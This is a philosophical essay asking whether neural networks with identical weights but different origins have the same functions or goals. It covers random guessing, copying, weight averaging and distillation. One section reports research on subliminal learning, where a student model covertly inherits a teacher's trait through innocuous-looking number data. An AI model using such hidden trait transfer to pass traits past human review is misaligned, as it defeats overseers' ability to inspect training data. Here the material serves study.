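Finding the good subnetwork still requires a search. Ramanujan and colleagues gave every connection a score, ran the network using only the highest-scoring connections, and repeatedly adjusted the scores using the slope of the loss. This is ordinary training applied to scores instead of weights. Switching off a connection also amounts to setting its weight to 0, so the subnetwork's weights are no longer simply the ones the program drew.

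In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) kept every connection and gave each one a few random values, again using trained scores to choose among them. A digit classifier with two values per connection reached 97.0% on test pictures, while an untrained network with one value per connection got 10%, no better than chance. Training never changed the random values, but the training data determined which of the 2^266,000 possible combinations the classifier used across its roughly 266,000 connections. Tracing each weight to its random draw would therefore miss the history of selection, which lies in the choice of combination.

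### Guessing around a trained network

Random guessing does work for large language models that have already been through most of their training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) start with a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and add a small random number to every weight. They make thousands of altered models this way, score each on a small set of problems, and keep the best, typically 50, which vote on each answer. On tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computing, although voting improves those methods too.

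The method relies on useful alterations being common near the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola measured what share of random alterations improved a model's score by a given margin. Across models with half a billion to 32 billion weights, the share rose with size, and on some tasks most alterations helped. Without pretraining, random alterations achieved almost nothing at any size. The gains were partly superficial. On a set of school maths problems, 12.3% of answers became correct because the altered models solved problems the original had got wrong, but another 19.0% became correct only because the answers were now in the format the marking program expected.

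None of these models is a Swampman, because an altered model gets nearly all its abilities from the pretrained model and inherits that model's training history. Only the alteration is accidental, and whether it stays depends on the test result, much as whether a mutation stays depends on natural selection.

### Which of these networks has no history of selection

Suppose a program randomly draws the weights of a maze network once, nobody tests the network, and by luck it would steer figures to the exit. Nothing the network does explains why it has these weights or why they are still stored, so it is a true Swampman. Its architecture has a history, because researchers settled on components such as ReLU after much trial and error, but that history favoured networks that learn well, not networks with any particular goal. Untested random networks are very common because ordinary training usually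 starts from one, but few would be good at anything.

A test would not necessarily change this. If the owner ran one out of curiosity and would have kept the network whatever the result, the result doesn't explain why the network is there. In guess-and-check, the result does explain it, since the program kept the network because it passed and would have discarded it if it had failed. Passing is therefore the kind of past effect that etiological functions depend on.

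A randomly drawn network that was never tested can have exactly the same weights as one that was kept because it passed a test. This can happen because a program can draw at most one network per seed. Suppose one engineer tries the seeds from 1 to 65,536, and only seed 40,417 produces a network that passes her test. Another engineer runs the same program with seed 40,417 because those are the last digits of his phone number, and he never tests the result. Their networks have identical weights, but only hers was selected for passing a test. With 32-bit seeds, the chance that an arbitrarily chosen seed matches hers is about one in 4.3 billion, which is vastly greater than 2^(−16,000,000). If he chose the seed because her network had passed, he would in effect be copying it.

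A network can also acquire a history of selection after the draw. Suppose a warehouse installs an untested random network to route its parcels. A month later the manager finds that the parcels are reaching the right bays and keeps the network for that reason. Its weights haven't changed, but its success now helps to explain why it is still there. Davidson also thought that Swampman needed time, but for causal contact with the things Swampman talks about, not for selection. If the network had stayed only because nobody got round to replacing it, it would still have no history of selection. An untested draw therefore remains a Swampman, while the warehouse network stops being one at the manager's review and the successful guess stops being one as soon as the program keeps it.

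### Whether one round of choosing is enough

One objection is that choosing a single network from a batch is too little to count as selection. Natural selection works through many generations of copying with small changes, each building on the last, while guess-and-check involves no copying or accumulated change. It is more like picking up a stone on a beach because it would make a good doorstop, when that use does not explain how the stone got its shape.

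The objection is correct that the test cannot explain how the weights got their arrangement, because the program drew them before the test began. But the test can explain why the program kept them. If selection requires copying with variation, ordinary training doesn't qualify either, because it adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. If selection requires many rounds, we have to specify how many, and the number of rounds is a poor measure of how demanding the choice was. Sixteen rounds that each halve a pool of 65,536 networks leave one network, and so does a single round that only one network passes.

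It is less clear what one round implies for the parts of a network. Teleosemantics assigns functions to inner states, but guess-and-check keeps or discards whole networks. In the three-neuron example, 75 of the 84 settings that give 0 for negative inputs have one working neuron and two idle ones, and the program keeps all three. Such a network would fail the test if either of the working neuron's weights were 0, but it would pass whatever the idle neurons' spare weights were. It is therefore reasonable to say that the program kept the network because of what the working neuron does, although it never compared that neuron with another.

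A short test also leaves it unclear which effect the program selected for. A network that correctly labels 16 pictures of 0s and 7s may be telling the digits apart or detecting whether the figure has a hole in the middle. If both rules give the right answer for all 16 pictures, the test gives no reason to prefer either description. Ordinary training has the same problem whenever two rules agree on all its examples, as in CoinRun, but it can use enough examples to rule out many more alternatives. Guess-and-check can't do that in practice, because a random network whose answers were like coin tosses would pass a test of 1,000 pictures only once in about 10³⁰¹ draws.

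## Tracing the origin: copied, merged and distilled networks

People usually run a copy of a trained network rather than the original. Engineers also make new networks by averaging the weights of several others or by training one network to reproduce another's outputs. All these networks have weights that depend on networks somebody trained, so they aren't accidents like an untested random draw. It is less clear how much of the older networks' history counts as part of the new networks' own.

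### Copies

A computer copies a weight file by reading each bit and writing the same bit elsewhere. The copy has its weights because the original had them, and if training had given the original different weights, the copy would have those instead. The networks trained by the two engineers who happened to use the same seed had no such connection, since either could have been different without affecting the other.

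Millikan's theory of functions starts from copying. As Matthen explains in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, she reasoned that if functions depend on copying, they also depend on the earlier items and on the circumstances in which copies of some things survived and others did not. In a passage quoted by Buller, she adds that the earlier items must have had similar traits, and that those traits must have helped get them copied. Millikan argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) that theories that ignore history deal badly with items that cannot perform their functions.

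Suppose people copy the exit-trained maze network because it steers figures to exits. Each copy then exists partly because an earlier network with the same weights reached exits, so reaching exits is the copy's function even if nobody ever runs it. If a faulty download scrambled some of the weights, the damaged copy would still have that function but fail to perform it.

Taken strictly, this gives the copies a function that the original lacks, because the original is not a copy of anything. Millikan avoids this problem with what she calls derived functions. A chameleon may take on a colour pattern that no chameleon has had before, but the pattern is still for camouflage because the colour-changing mechanism is for producing camouflage. Similarly, people keep reusing training programs because the programs produce networks that do what was rewarded. A network trained with rewards for reaching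 exits could derive the function of reaching exits from the program that made it. Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that even Justin Garson, who defends a rival theory, concedes that this idea might cover new traits with no selection history of their own.

### A copy put to a new use

Suppose a firm that inspects emergency signs downloads a copy of the exit-trained network and uses it to find green signs. Opening a paint tin with a screwdriver doesn't change what the screwdriver is for, and by the same reasoning the firm's copy still has the function of reaching exits. The philosopher Schwartz points out that Millikan's account, like Karen Neander's similar one, sets no limit on when the relevant selection happened. On either account, the old function could survive any number of years of new use.

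The new use can still add a function, even though the weights stay the same throughout. If the firm's staff make more copies because the network is good at finding signs, the later copies exist partly because earlier ones found signs. The later copies then have two functions, finding exits and finding signs, and in the maze with a green sign over a dead end they perform the second but fail at the first. On an account that counts only recent selection, finding exits would eventually stop being one of their functions.

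*Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that philosophers have relied too much on biology here, and that to understand what artefacts are for, they should study how people reproduce and use them. In this example, the use changes as soon as the firm installs the network, but the reasons for copying it change only later. Someone who thinks a copy's function can change has to decide which of these events changes it.

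### Averaging weights

Merging combines several networks with the same architecture into one. The simplest method is to average them weight by weight. If *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are the lists of weights of *k* networks, then

*w*(merged) = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ) / *k*

The calculation uses no examples, rewards or slopes, and nothing guarantees that the result will work. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

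*f*(*x*) = relu(*ax*) + relu(*bx*)

where relu, as before, turns negative numbers into 0. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the first neuron responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, and the output is the absolute value of *x*, written |*x*|, which is 3 for both 3 and −3. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, the neurons swap roles and the output is again |*x*|. But the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0), and a network with these weights always outputs 0. Averaging two networks that never make a mistake has produced one that is wrong for every input except 0.

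The problem is that the two networks have their neurons in opposite orders. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), explains that networks trained separately from different random weights have unrelated neuron orders, so simply averaging their weights usually produces a network that doesn't work. Engineers avoid this by merging copies of one pretrained model after fine-tuning each copy, which means training it further on a narrower task. Because the copies share a starting point, each neuron keeps roughly the role it had in the pretrained model.

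Fine-tuned copies also tend to have weights that are close together. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why this helps. The loss of the average of two networks exceeds the mean of their separate losses by at most

(*K*/8) ‖*w*₁ − *w*₂‖²

where *K* limits how quickly the slopes of the loss can change. Halving the distance between the networks divides this bound by four.

Merging can also work with the two-neuron network. In one such case, training starts at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1. The network trains on one example with the input 1, then on one with the input −1.

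| Run | Target for input 1 | Target for input −1 | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 1.25 | 1 | (1.25, −1) |
| Second parent | 0.75 | 1 | (0.75, −1) |
| Direct training on \|*x*\| | 1 | 1 | (1, −1) |

Averaging the two parents' weights gives (1, −1), the same weights that direct training produced. A computer can store every number involved exactly, so the merged and directly trained networks are strict twins. Yet neither parent computes |*x*|, and neither received the correct value for the input 1.

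Merging also works in networks large enough to be useful. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) took CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. The best of the 72 networks labelled 80.38% of the test pictures correctly. A network made by averaging the weights of all 72 scored slightly lower, at 79.97%, but it scored 51.45% against the best network's 47.83% on five collections of pictures unlike the training ones, such as sketches.

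The researchers also built a "greedy soup". They ranked the networks by their scores on a separate set of pictures and went down the list, keeping a network in the average only if adding it did not lower the average's score. This merge scored 81.03% on ImageNet, higher than any single network.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues worked with the changes that fine-tuning makes. They subtracted the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned weights to get a task vector *τ*, then made new networks with the formula

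*w*(new) = *w*(pretrained) + *λτ*

where *λ* is a multiplier. Adding the task vectors for two image tasks kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised networks on average, and the best merge for all eight tasks kept 91.2%.

They also subtracted a task vector. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and hardly affected its ability to predict ordinary text.

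Later work examines why this arithmetic works. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) suggests that when two task vectors are added to a network, its internal activity is approximately the sum of the activity in two networks with one vector each. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) studies the general formula, which gives each task vector its own multiplier. Averaging *k* networks fine-tuned from the same model is the special case in which every multiplier is 1/*k*.

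### What history a merge can claim

In that special case, the average equals the pretrained weights plus 1/*k* of every update that any parent received, because each task vector is the sum of all the updates in one fine-tuning run. In the two-neuron example, training raised *a* by 0.75 in one parent and by 0.25 in the other. Adding half of each increase to the starting value of 0.5 gives 1.

Past updates therefore fully explain the merge's weights, although the merge itself was never updated. But the training program made each update to lower the loss at the parent's weights at that moment, without checking whether the same change would help at the averaged weights. The (0, 0) network shows that averaging can undo changes that worked in the parents.

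Perhaps a merged network inherits functions from its parents as a child does, though only loosely, since a child gets whole genes from one parent or the other, while an averaged weight often matches neither parent's. The comparison works best when the parents share a function. All 72 CLIP networks labelled pictures, and their average labels pictures because they did. Song and Zheng also cite evidence that networks which merge well tend to work in similar ways internally, so there are usually some shared mechanisms to inherit.

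The maze twins are a harder case. Their weights are identical, so merging the exit-trained and sign-trained networks by averaging produces a third network with the same weights. The run that rewarded exits and the run that rewarded signs contributed equally to this network, so its inheritance gives no reason to prefer one function to the other.

A merged model can't simply inherit its function from the training that produced its updates, because an update can be subtracted. The only fine-tuning behind the less toxic GPT-2 was training to produce toxic text. If that fixed the model's function, its function would be to produce toxic text and it would be failing 99.2% of the time, which is hard to believe. The researchers subtracted the vector to make the model less toxic, and a sensible account of the model's history has to include that.

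Derived functions are one way to take people's reasons for merging into account. If an engineer uses a merging program to make a network that computes |*x*|, the merged network could have the function of computing |*x*| even if its weights turn out to be (0, 0). Millikan accepts that some things can't perform their derived functions, because the devices that produce these things sometimes work in abnormal conditions. On this view, the (0, 0) network is a failed attempt at computing |*x*|, even though no network with its weights has ever computed |*x*|.

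A merged network gains some selection history of its own when researchers choose it from among several merges. The average of all 72 CLIP networks had no such history when the researchers made it, because its weights would have been the same whatever it scored. For the greedy soup, the researchers used the scores of actual averages to decide which networks to keep, so the soup has its weights partly because merged networks labelled pictures well. Ilharco and colleagues likewise used test scores to choose *λ*.

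This resembles guess-and-check, except that most of the candidates already work. *Functions and Populations* (2024) argues that an activity can be a function because it helped some members of a population persist when others didn't. The members don't need to be copied, but they must affect one another's chances of persisting, as rival merges do if an engineer can keep only one. If she keeps the merged maze twin because it beat other merges at reaching exits, she has a reason she lacked before the test to say that it is for reaching exits.

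### Distillation

Distillation does train the new network directly, but with another network's outputs in place of the right answers. Engineers call the network that supplies the outputs the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. Suppose both assign a probability to each possible answer *v*. A common loss for one input is

*L* = Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) log[*p*ₜ(*v*) / *p*ₛ(*v*)]

where *p*ₜ is the teacher's probability, *p*ₛ is the student's, and the sum runs over all the answers. The loss is 0 if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. If the teacher gives two doors probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gives each 0.5, the loss is about 0.19, using natural logarithms. The formula doesn't mention which door is correct. If the teacher prefers the wrong door, the student reaches the lowest loss by preferring it just as strongly.

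This suggests that training selects the student for imitating the teacher rather than for doing the teacher's task. But the engineers probably chose that teacher because it did the task well. An apprentice is still learning to make bread even if the master baker judges the loaves only by how closely they resemble his own. Imitation explains each change training made to the student, while the teacher's success at the task explains why anyone trained the student this way. Someone with a history-based account has to decide which explanation determines the student's function.

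In the dead end, a student that imitates the exit-trained network well will follow the green sign, as its teacher does. This is a mistake if the student's goal is to reach the exit, but a success if its goal is to do what its teacher would do. Imitation seems an odd goal to attribute to the student, however, because it has no contact with the teacher after training and need not represent the teacher internally.

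*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a student can end up with its teacher's exact weights when both are linear classifiers, simple models that multiply each of *d* inputs by one weight and add up the results. A student that starts with all its weights at 0 and trains on at least *d* random examples will almost surely converge to its teacher's exact weights. With fewer examples, it gets only as close as those examples allow.

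If the teacher's weights are (2, 1) and the only example is the input (1, 1), the student approaches (1.5, 1.5), which gives the same total of 3 for that input. With the input (1, 0) added, the student approaches (2, 1). In the limit, then, a classifier trained on correct answers and one trained only to imitate it have the same weights.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher's outputs can pass on more than the trainers intend. In *Subclass Distillation* (2020), a student network learned to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 with an error rate of 2.06%, without labels showing which group any digit belonged to. It trained only on how the teacher divided its probability among the subclasses within each group.

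Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case in 2025, called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it with variations in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a language model to love some animal, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything else and use 10,000 of the rest to fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction. Finally, they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

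With a teacher that loved wolves, the share of the student's replies mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in one set-up. The figure was only 12.9% when the researchers left out the general instruction that had accompanied the training examples, which gave the model's name and described it as a helpful assistant. The effect appeared when they fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

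Tang, Anand and Paulo did find the effect after training all the weights of a smaller model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). So the effect is fragile, but not confined to LoRA.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the effect. Students also learned random steering vectors, which had no clear meaning.

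The instructed teacher was never rewarded for loving wolves, and the student was trained only to predict numbers. One can therefore regard the student's preference as a by-product, like the noise a heart makes. Training kept the new vector because it helped to predict the numbers, and the vector happened to make the student talk about wolves. But the student also has the vector because the teacher had a similar one, and a teacher with a different preference would have given it a different vector. That is close to copying, and someone who thinks that copies inherit functions might say that the student inherited a function from the teacher's instruction.

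It is also unclear whether these students acquire preferences at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments can't distinguish acquiring a preference for owls from acquiring the concept of owls. A model that is more likely to mention owls may not prefer them. Transfer is also sometimes inaccurate. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

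### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about students and teachers that start with the same weights. In a simple example, each network has two weights. Its main output is their sum, which should be 1, and its extra output is the first weight. The teacher and student both start with weights of 0, and one training step on the main output moves each of the teacher's weights to 0.1. The student then trains only to match the teacher's extra output, so its first weight approaches 0.1. Its main output therefore also rises from 0 towards 0.1, closer to the right answer, although the student received no information about the main output.

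If the student had started with a first weight of 0.5, matching the teacher would have lowered its main output from 0.5 to 0.1, which is further from the right answer.

The general argument also assumes a single small step by each network. Let *w*₀ be the shared starting weights and *g* the slopes of the teacher's loss there. The teacher moves by −*η*ₜ*g*, where *η*ₜ is its step size. Let *J* be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output the student has to match. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about −*η*ₜ*Jg*. If the student's loss is half the squared difference, its step of size *η* changes its weights by about −*ηη*ₜ*J*ᵀ*Jg*, where *J*ᵀ is *J* with rows and columns swapped. The student's loss on the teacher's task then changes by about

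*g* · (−*ηη*ₜ*J*ᵀ*Jg*) = −*ηη*ₜ‖*Jg*‖²

A squared length is never negative, so to this approximation imitation can't make the student worse at the teacher's task, whatever inputs the student trains on. Imitation makes the student better unless the teacher's step left the matched outputs unchanged. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this result for networks with extra outputs.

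Real training takes many steps, and the theorem doesn't cover the later ones. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested multi-step training on a digit classifier with ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones. They trained the teacher on the digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student averaged 55.28% accuracy on real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

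At each step, the researchers compared the update that would improve imitation with the one that would improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, but on about 78% of steps they pointed slightly in the same direction. When the researchers removed the part of the update that also helped with digits, the student's accuracy fell to 10.14%, though it imitated the extra outputs as well as before. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that the student's accuracy rises and then falls as training moves the teacher further from their shared starting point, which fits an argument that relies on small steps.

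A shared start makes transfer much stronger, but it isn't always necessary. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned students on number sequences from teachers that favoured particular animals, and compared them with control students whose sequences came from models without the preference. They varied what the student's and teacher's base models had in common:

| What the base models shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
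|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the smallest of these effects was larger than chance would explain. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires student and teacher to share a starting point unless training on similar data gives them similar internal structures. That exception might explain some of the weaker transfers. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its number sequences, student-teacher pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

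A shared start also complicates the claim that the student got its preference from the teacher. The student learned what wolves are during the pretraining it shares with the teacher. Training on the teacher's numbers only makes it more likely to mention them. Much of the history behind the new preference was therefore the student's own before it saw the teacher's outputs.

### Stating the strict case

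Apart from small examples like these, a merged or distilled network will rarely have the same weights as one trained directly for the same task. Merging usually produces weights that no training run reached. A distilled student is often smaller than its teacher, which rules out identical weights. Even a student of the same size gets different updates than it would if it were trained on the right answers, and the experiments with altered weights showed that small differences early in training can lead to very different results. A strict case about large networks therefore has to stipulate that the weights match.

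A stipulation that two networks have identical weights should say why the weights match. If an engineer adjusted a merged network until its weights equalled another network's, she in effect copied that network, and the merged one may inherit its functions. The stipulation should also say whether anyone tested either network and kept it for its results. It should place both networks in the same surroundings, because on some current-structure accounts goals depend partly on surroundings. A full statement might read as follows:

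> Ada and Ben each have a maze network, with the same architecture and bit-identical weights. Ada trained hers from random weights with a reward for reaching exits. Ben made his by averaging the weights of two networks that other people had trained, one to reach green signs and one to avoid walls. He has never trained or tested the averaged network, and he knows nothing about Ada's, so the match is a coincidence. Both networks now run in the same mazes on the same kind of machine. Do they have the same goals?

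In a distillation version of this case, Ben trains his network from different random weights to match a teacher's outputs. The description also has to include what the teacher's own training rewarded. If the teacher is Ada's network, the match between their networks is no longer a coincidence, because Ben trained his to behave like hers. The merging case can also include selection, with Ben making a hundred averages and keeping the one that reaches the most exits. The weights could be the same in all these versions, but in the last one, Ben kept the network partly because it reaches exits.

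## What history-based accounts say about each case

Ada's and Ben's maze networks have the same weights, but on a history-based account this isn't enough to show that they have the same goals. The answer also depends on what kind of history a goal requires. For Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, it is a history of selection, and for Fred Dretske, it is a history of learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, requires a particular kind of learning that many trained networks never go through, so on his account a network can have a long training history and no goals.

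### Functions from selection

Suppose a man has a heart attack, and at the same moment an accidental duplicate of him forms in a swamp, gripping its chest just as he does. Something is wrong with the man, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped blood and his is failing to pump it. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, uses this case to explain why philosophers like Millikan and Neander think nothing is wrong with the duplicate. It has no history that gives its heart-like organ the job of pumping blood, so the organ can't be failing to do its job.

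The same reasoning applies to minds. A state represents something only if it can be right or wrong by some standard. On this view, such standards come from a history of selection, which Swampman lacks.

The heart attack case closely resembles that of the copy of the exit-trained network that a faulty download scrambled. Suppose that this copy steers figures into corners, and that a program drawing weights at random happens to produce the same scrambled set, which nobody tests. On history-based accounts, the damaged copy is failing to reach exits, but the random network isn't failing at anything, even though it steers figures into the same corners.

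Lalor reports that Millikan and Neander also think learning can't supply the missing standards on its own. In their view, a creature has to start with some basic perceptual states, such as states that represent edges, and only evolution can make those states represent anything. Without them, Swampman can only "replica-learn", in Neander's phrase, and so he acquires only replica-beliefs and replica-desires.

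Applied strictly to networks, this view would imply that Ada's network and Ben's do not differ in their goals, because neither has any. No network evolved, so training one would count as training a replica. Millikan's derived functions offer a way to avoid this conclusion. If a network derives its function from the program that trained it, the coin-rewarded agent has the function of reaching coins, and its twin has the function of reaching the end of the level.

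On a history-based account, the first agent can be for reaching coins even though it appears not to react to them. In the training levels a coin always lay beside the end wall, so any internal state that responded to the wall also carried information about the coin. A teleosemanticist can say that this state had the function of indicating coins, which it did by responding to the wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the state misrepresented where the coin was. In the twin, the same state would have correctly represented the end of the level.

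### Functions from learning

The philosopher Dretske's theory of action relies on the individual's own learning. Butlin sets out the theory's three conditions for action. A system must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, it must learn to produce a certain output when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty will learn to peck when its visual system enters the state that correlates with red pellets. That state then causes the pecking because it correlated with red pellets in the past. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action and the state something like a belief that red pellets are there.

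The third condition separates the maze twins. Suppose both have an internal state that occurs whenever a green sign is in view. In the training mazes, this state correlated with both signs and exits. The exit-trained network learned to steer by it because it correlated with exits, which were all that earned rewards, while the sign-trained network did so because it correlated with signs.

Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter here, when evolution or design could equally well match a system's states and behaviour to its surroundings. Butlin answers that without the learning requirement, thermostats would perform actions, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this doesn't fully justify the requirement, since a thermostat could be disqualified by its extreme simplicity instead.

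Copies are awkward for Dretske's account, because a copy of a trained network hasn't learned anything itself. If every network had to do its own learning, installing a trained network on a thousand machines would produce a thousand systems that never act. Butlin's looser condition requires only that a system's outputs result from a process that includes learning. A copy meets this condition because learning produced the weights that were copied.

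Nicholas Shea, in a 2018 book that Butlin draws on, says that a feature can get a function in more than one way. If natural selection or learning from feedback makes a feature persist because of its effects, the feature has the function of producing those effects. Shea adds that a feature can also get a function by helping an organism to survive. He gives a list because a general rule about persistence would cover too much. A hole in a gas hose might last because the escaping gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but leaking gas isn't the hole's function. Learning belongs on the list because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about the same outcome in varied circumstances.

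On Shea's account, ordinary training can therefore give a network functions without any help from evolution, while an untested random network has none.

### Learning what leads to reward

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets Dretske's conditions. Training gave it a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs because of this correlation. Butlin thinks this shows the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but doesn't pursue anything.

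He traces the difference to how AlexNet learned. In supervised learning, the feedback is the right answer for the input just shown, and the system's answers don't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the feedback is only a score, and each action affects what the system faces next. To do well, the system has to learn which actions put it in a position to get rewards later.

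Q-learning, the method behind a system called DQN that learned to play Atari games, shows how this works. Suppose a figure has to cross two squares to reach an exit worth 10 points. On each square it can step forward or stay put, and staying put earns nothing. The program stores an estimate *Q* of how much reward will follow from each choice. After each step it calculates the error

*R* + γ*Q*(next) − *Q*(current)

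where *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(next) is the estimate for the best choice on the next square, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. It then moves *Q*(current) some of the way towards removing the error. Let γ be 0.5, let all the estimates start at 0, and let the program correct half of each error. The table follows the estimates for stepping forward over three attempts in which the figure goes straight to the exit.

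| Attempt | First square: error | First square: new estimate | Second square: error | Second square: new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

Stepping off the first square never earns points, but the estimate for that step rises because it leads to a square from which the figure can reach the exit. The program has learned to value an action for what it makes possible, and Butlin argues that agency requires this. On Butlin's account, an entity is an agent, and has goals, only if its outputs result from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how outputs lead, through later inputs, to reward. The program doesn't have to represent these connections explicitly. Averaging the total reward that followed each action is enough, because that total depends on where the action led.

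Supervised learning can produce the same numbers. Suppose a second program is given the finished estimates as correct answers: 2.5 for stepping forward from the first square, 8.75 for stepping forward from the second, and 0 for staying put. If its estimates start at 0, its loss is half the squared error and its step size is 1, they match these answers after one update. The two systems then store identical numbers and walk to the exit in the same way. They are too simple for anyone to care about their goals, but they are related in the same way as a large network that learns by trial and error and a student network that learns from its outputs.

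Butlin concludes that students of this kind are not agents. The teacher's moves are in the training data because they had instrumental value, meaning that they helped bring about later rewards. But the student's learning was not sensitive to that value, since it would have matched useless moves just as readily. So on this account the exit-trained network has a goal and its student does not, even if their weights are identical.

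The contrast between AlexNet and DQN gives this verdict less support than it may seem to, because the two networks differ in more than their histories. DQN stores estimates of future reward and AlexNet does not. Isolating the effect of history requires comparing a teacher with a student that has the same weights, and in that case it is much less obvious that one has a goal and the other doesn't. Butlin objects to accounts based on what happens just before an action, arguing that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning at that point. A critic can accept this and still say that having a goal depends on the stored estimates, regardless of how the network acquired them.

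Engineers often stop a network's training and then run it with fixed weights. Butlin holds that such a network is still an agent, even though it can no longer learn, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. He adds that a network becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. On this view, Swampman is not an agent when he first appears.

Butlin's account is less definite about what an agent's goal is. He explains outputs by their contribution to "greater reward over episodes of interaction", which suggests the goal is reward itself. The coin twins would then share a goal, since both learned to do what raised their scores. If the goal is instead whatever earned the reward, one twin's goal is the coin and the other's is the end of the level. This second reading fits frozen networks better, because after training there may be no score left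 to raise.

### Agents that would have adapted

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead identifies agents by what they would do if their actions had different effects. An agent would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions), at least if it could find out that the effects had changed. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

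Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the left or right square. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left:

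0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. Moving the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1 swaps the chances for left and right. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time also swaps them, and making both changes leaves them as they were. An agent that wants the cheese would choose left after either change alone, and right after both.

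Two computer programs each control a mouse in a simulation of this game. The first tries both directions many times, finds that right works better, and settles on "go right". An engineer then freezes this policy. The second program picks a direction at random, also gets "go right", and never tests it. If somebody moves the cheese to the left, both policies keep going right and get it only 30% of the time. Neither adapts, so neither frozen policy is an agent by this definition.

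But Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer can change if we include the process that created the system. A thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Similarly, if the cheese had usually been on the left, the first program would have learned to go left, so the trained policy and its training process together form an agent that pursues cheese. The random choice would have been the same wherever the cheese was, so including it makes no difference.

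Adding a test to the random choice makes a difference. If the second program keeps drawing policies until one gets the cheese in most of its trials, it will usually end up with "go left" when the cheese is usually on the left. The policy and this search would then form an agent, although the program never computed a slope. Butlin would be harder to persuade about either program's policy, because the mouse makes only one choice per attempt. He compares this kind of learning to finding out which of several slot machines pays best, and says it doesn't produce agents because no choice affects what the system faces next.

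This definition also distinguishes the coin twins if their training is included. If the training levels had contained coins in the middle, rewarding coins would probably have produced an agent that went to them, whereas rewarding the end of the level would not have favored such an agent. Langosco and colleagues' experiment supports the first claim, since their agent became much better at pursuing coins when a few training levels had them somewhere other than the end.

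This verdict is based on history, even though it concerns what would have happened, because the coin twins have the same dispositions now and only their pasts determine which training process belongs to each network.

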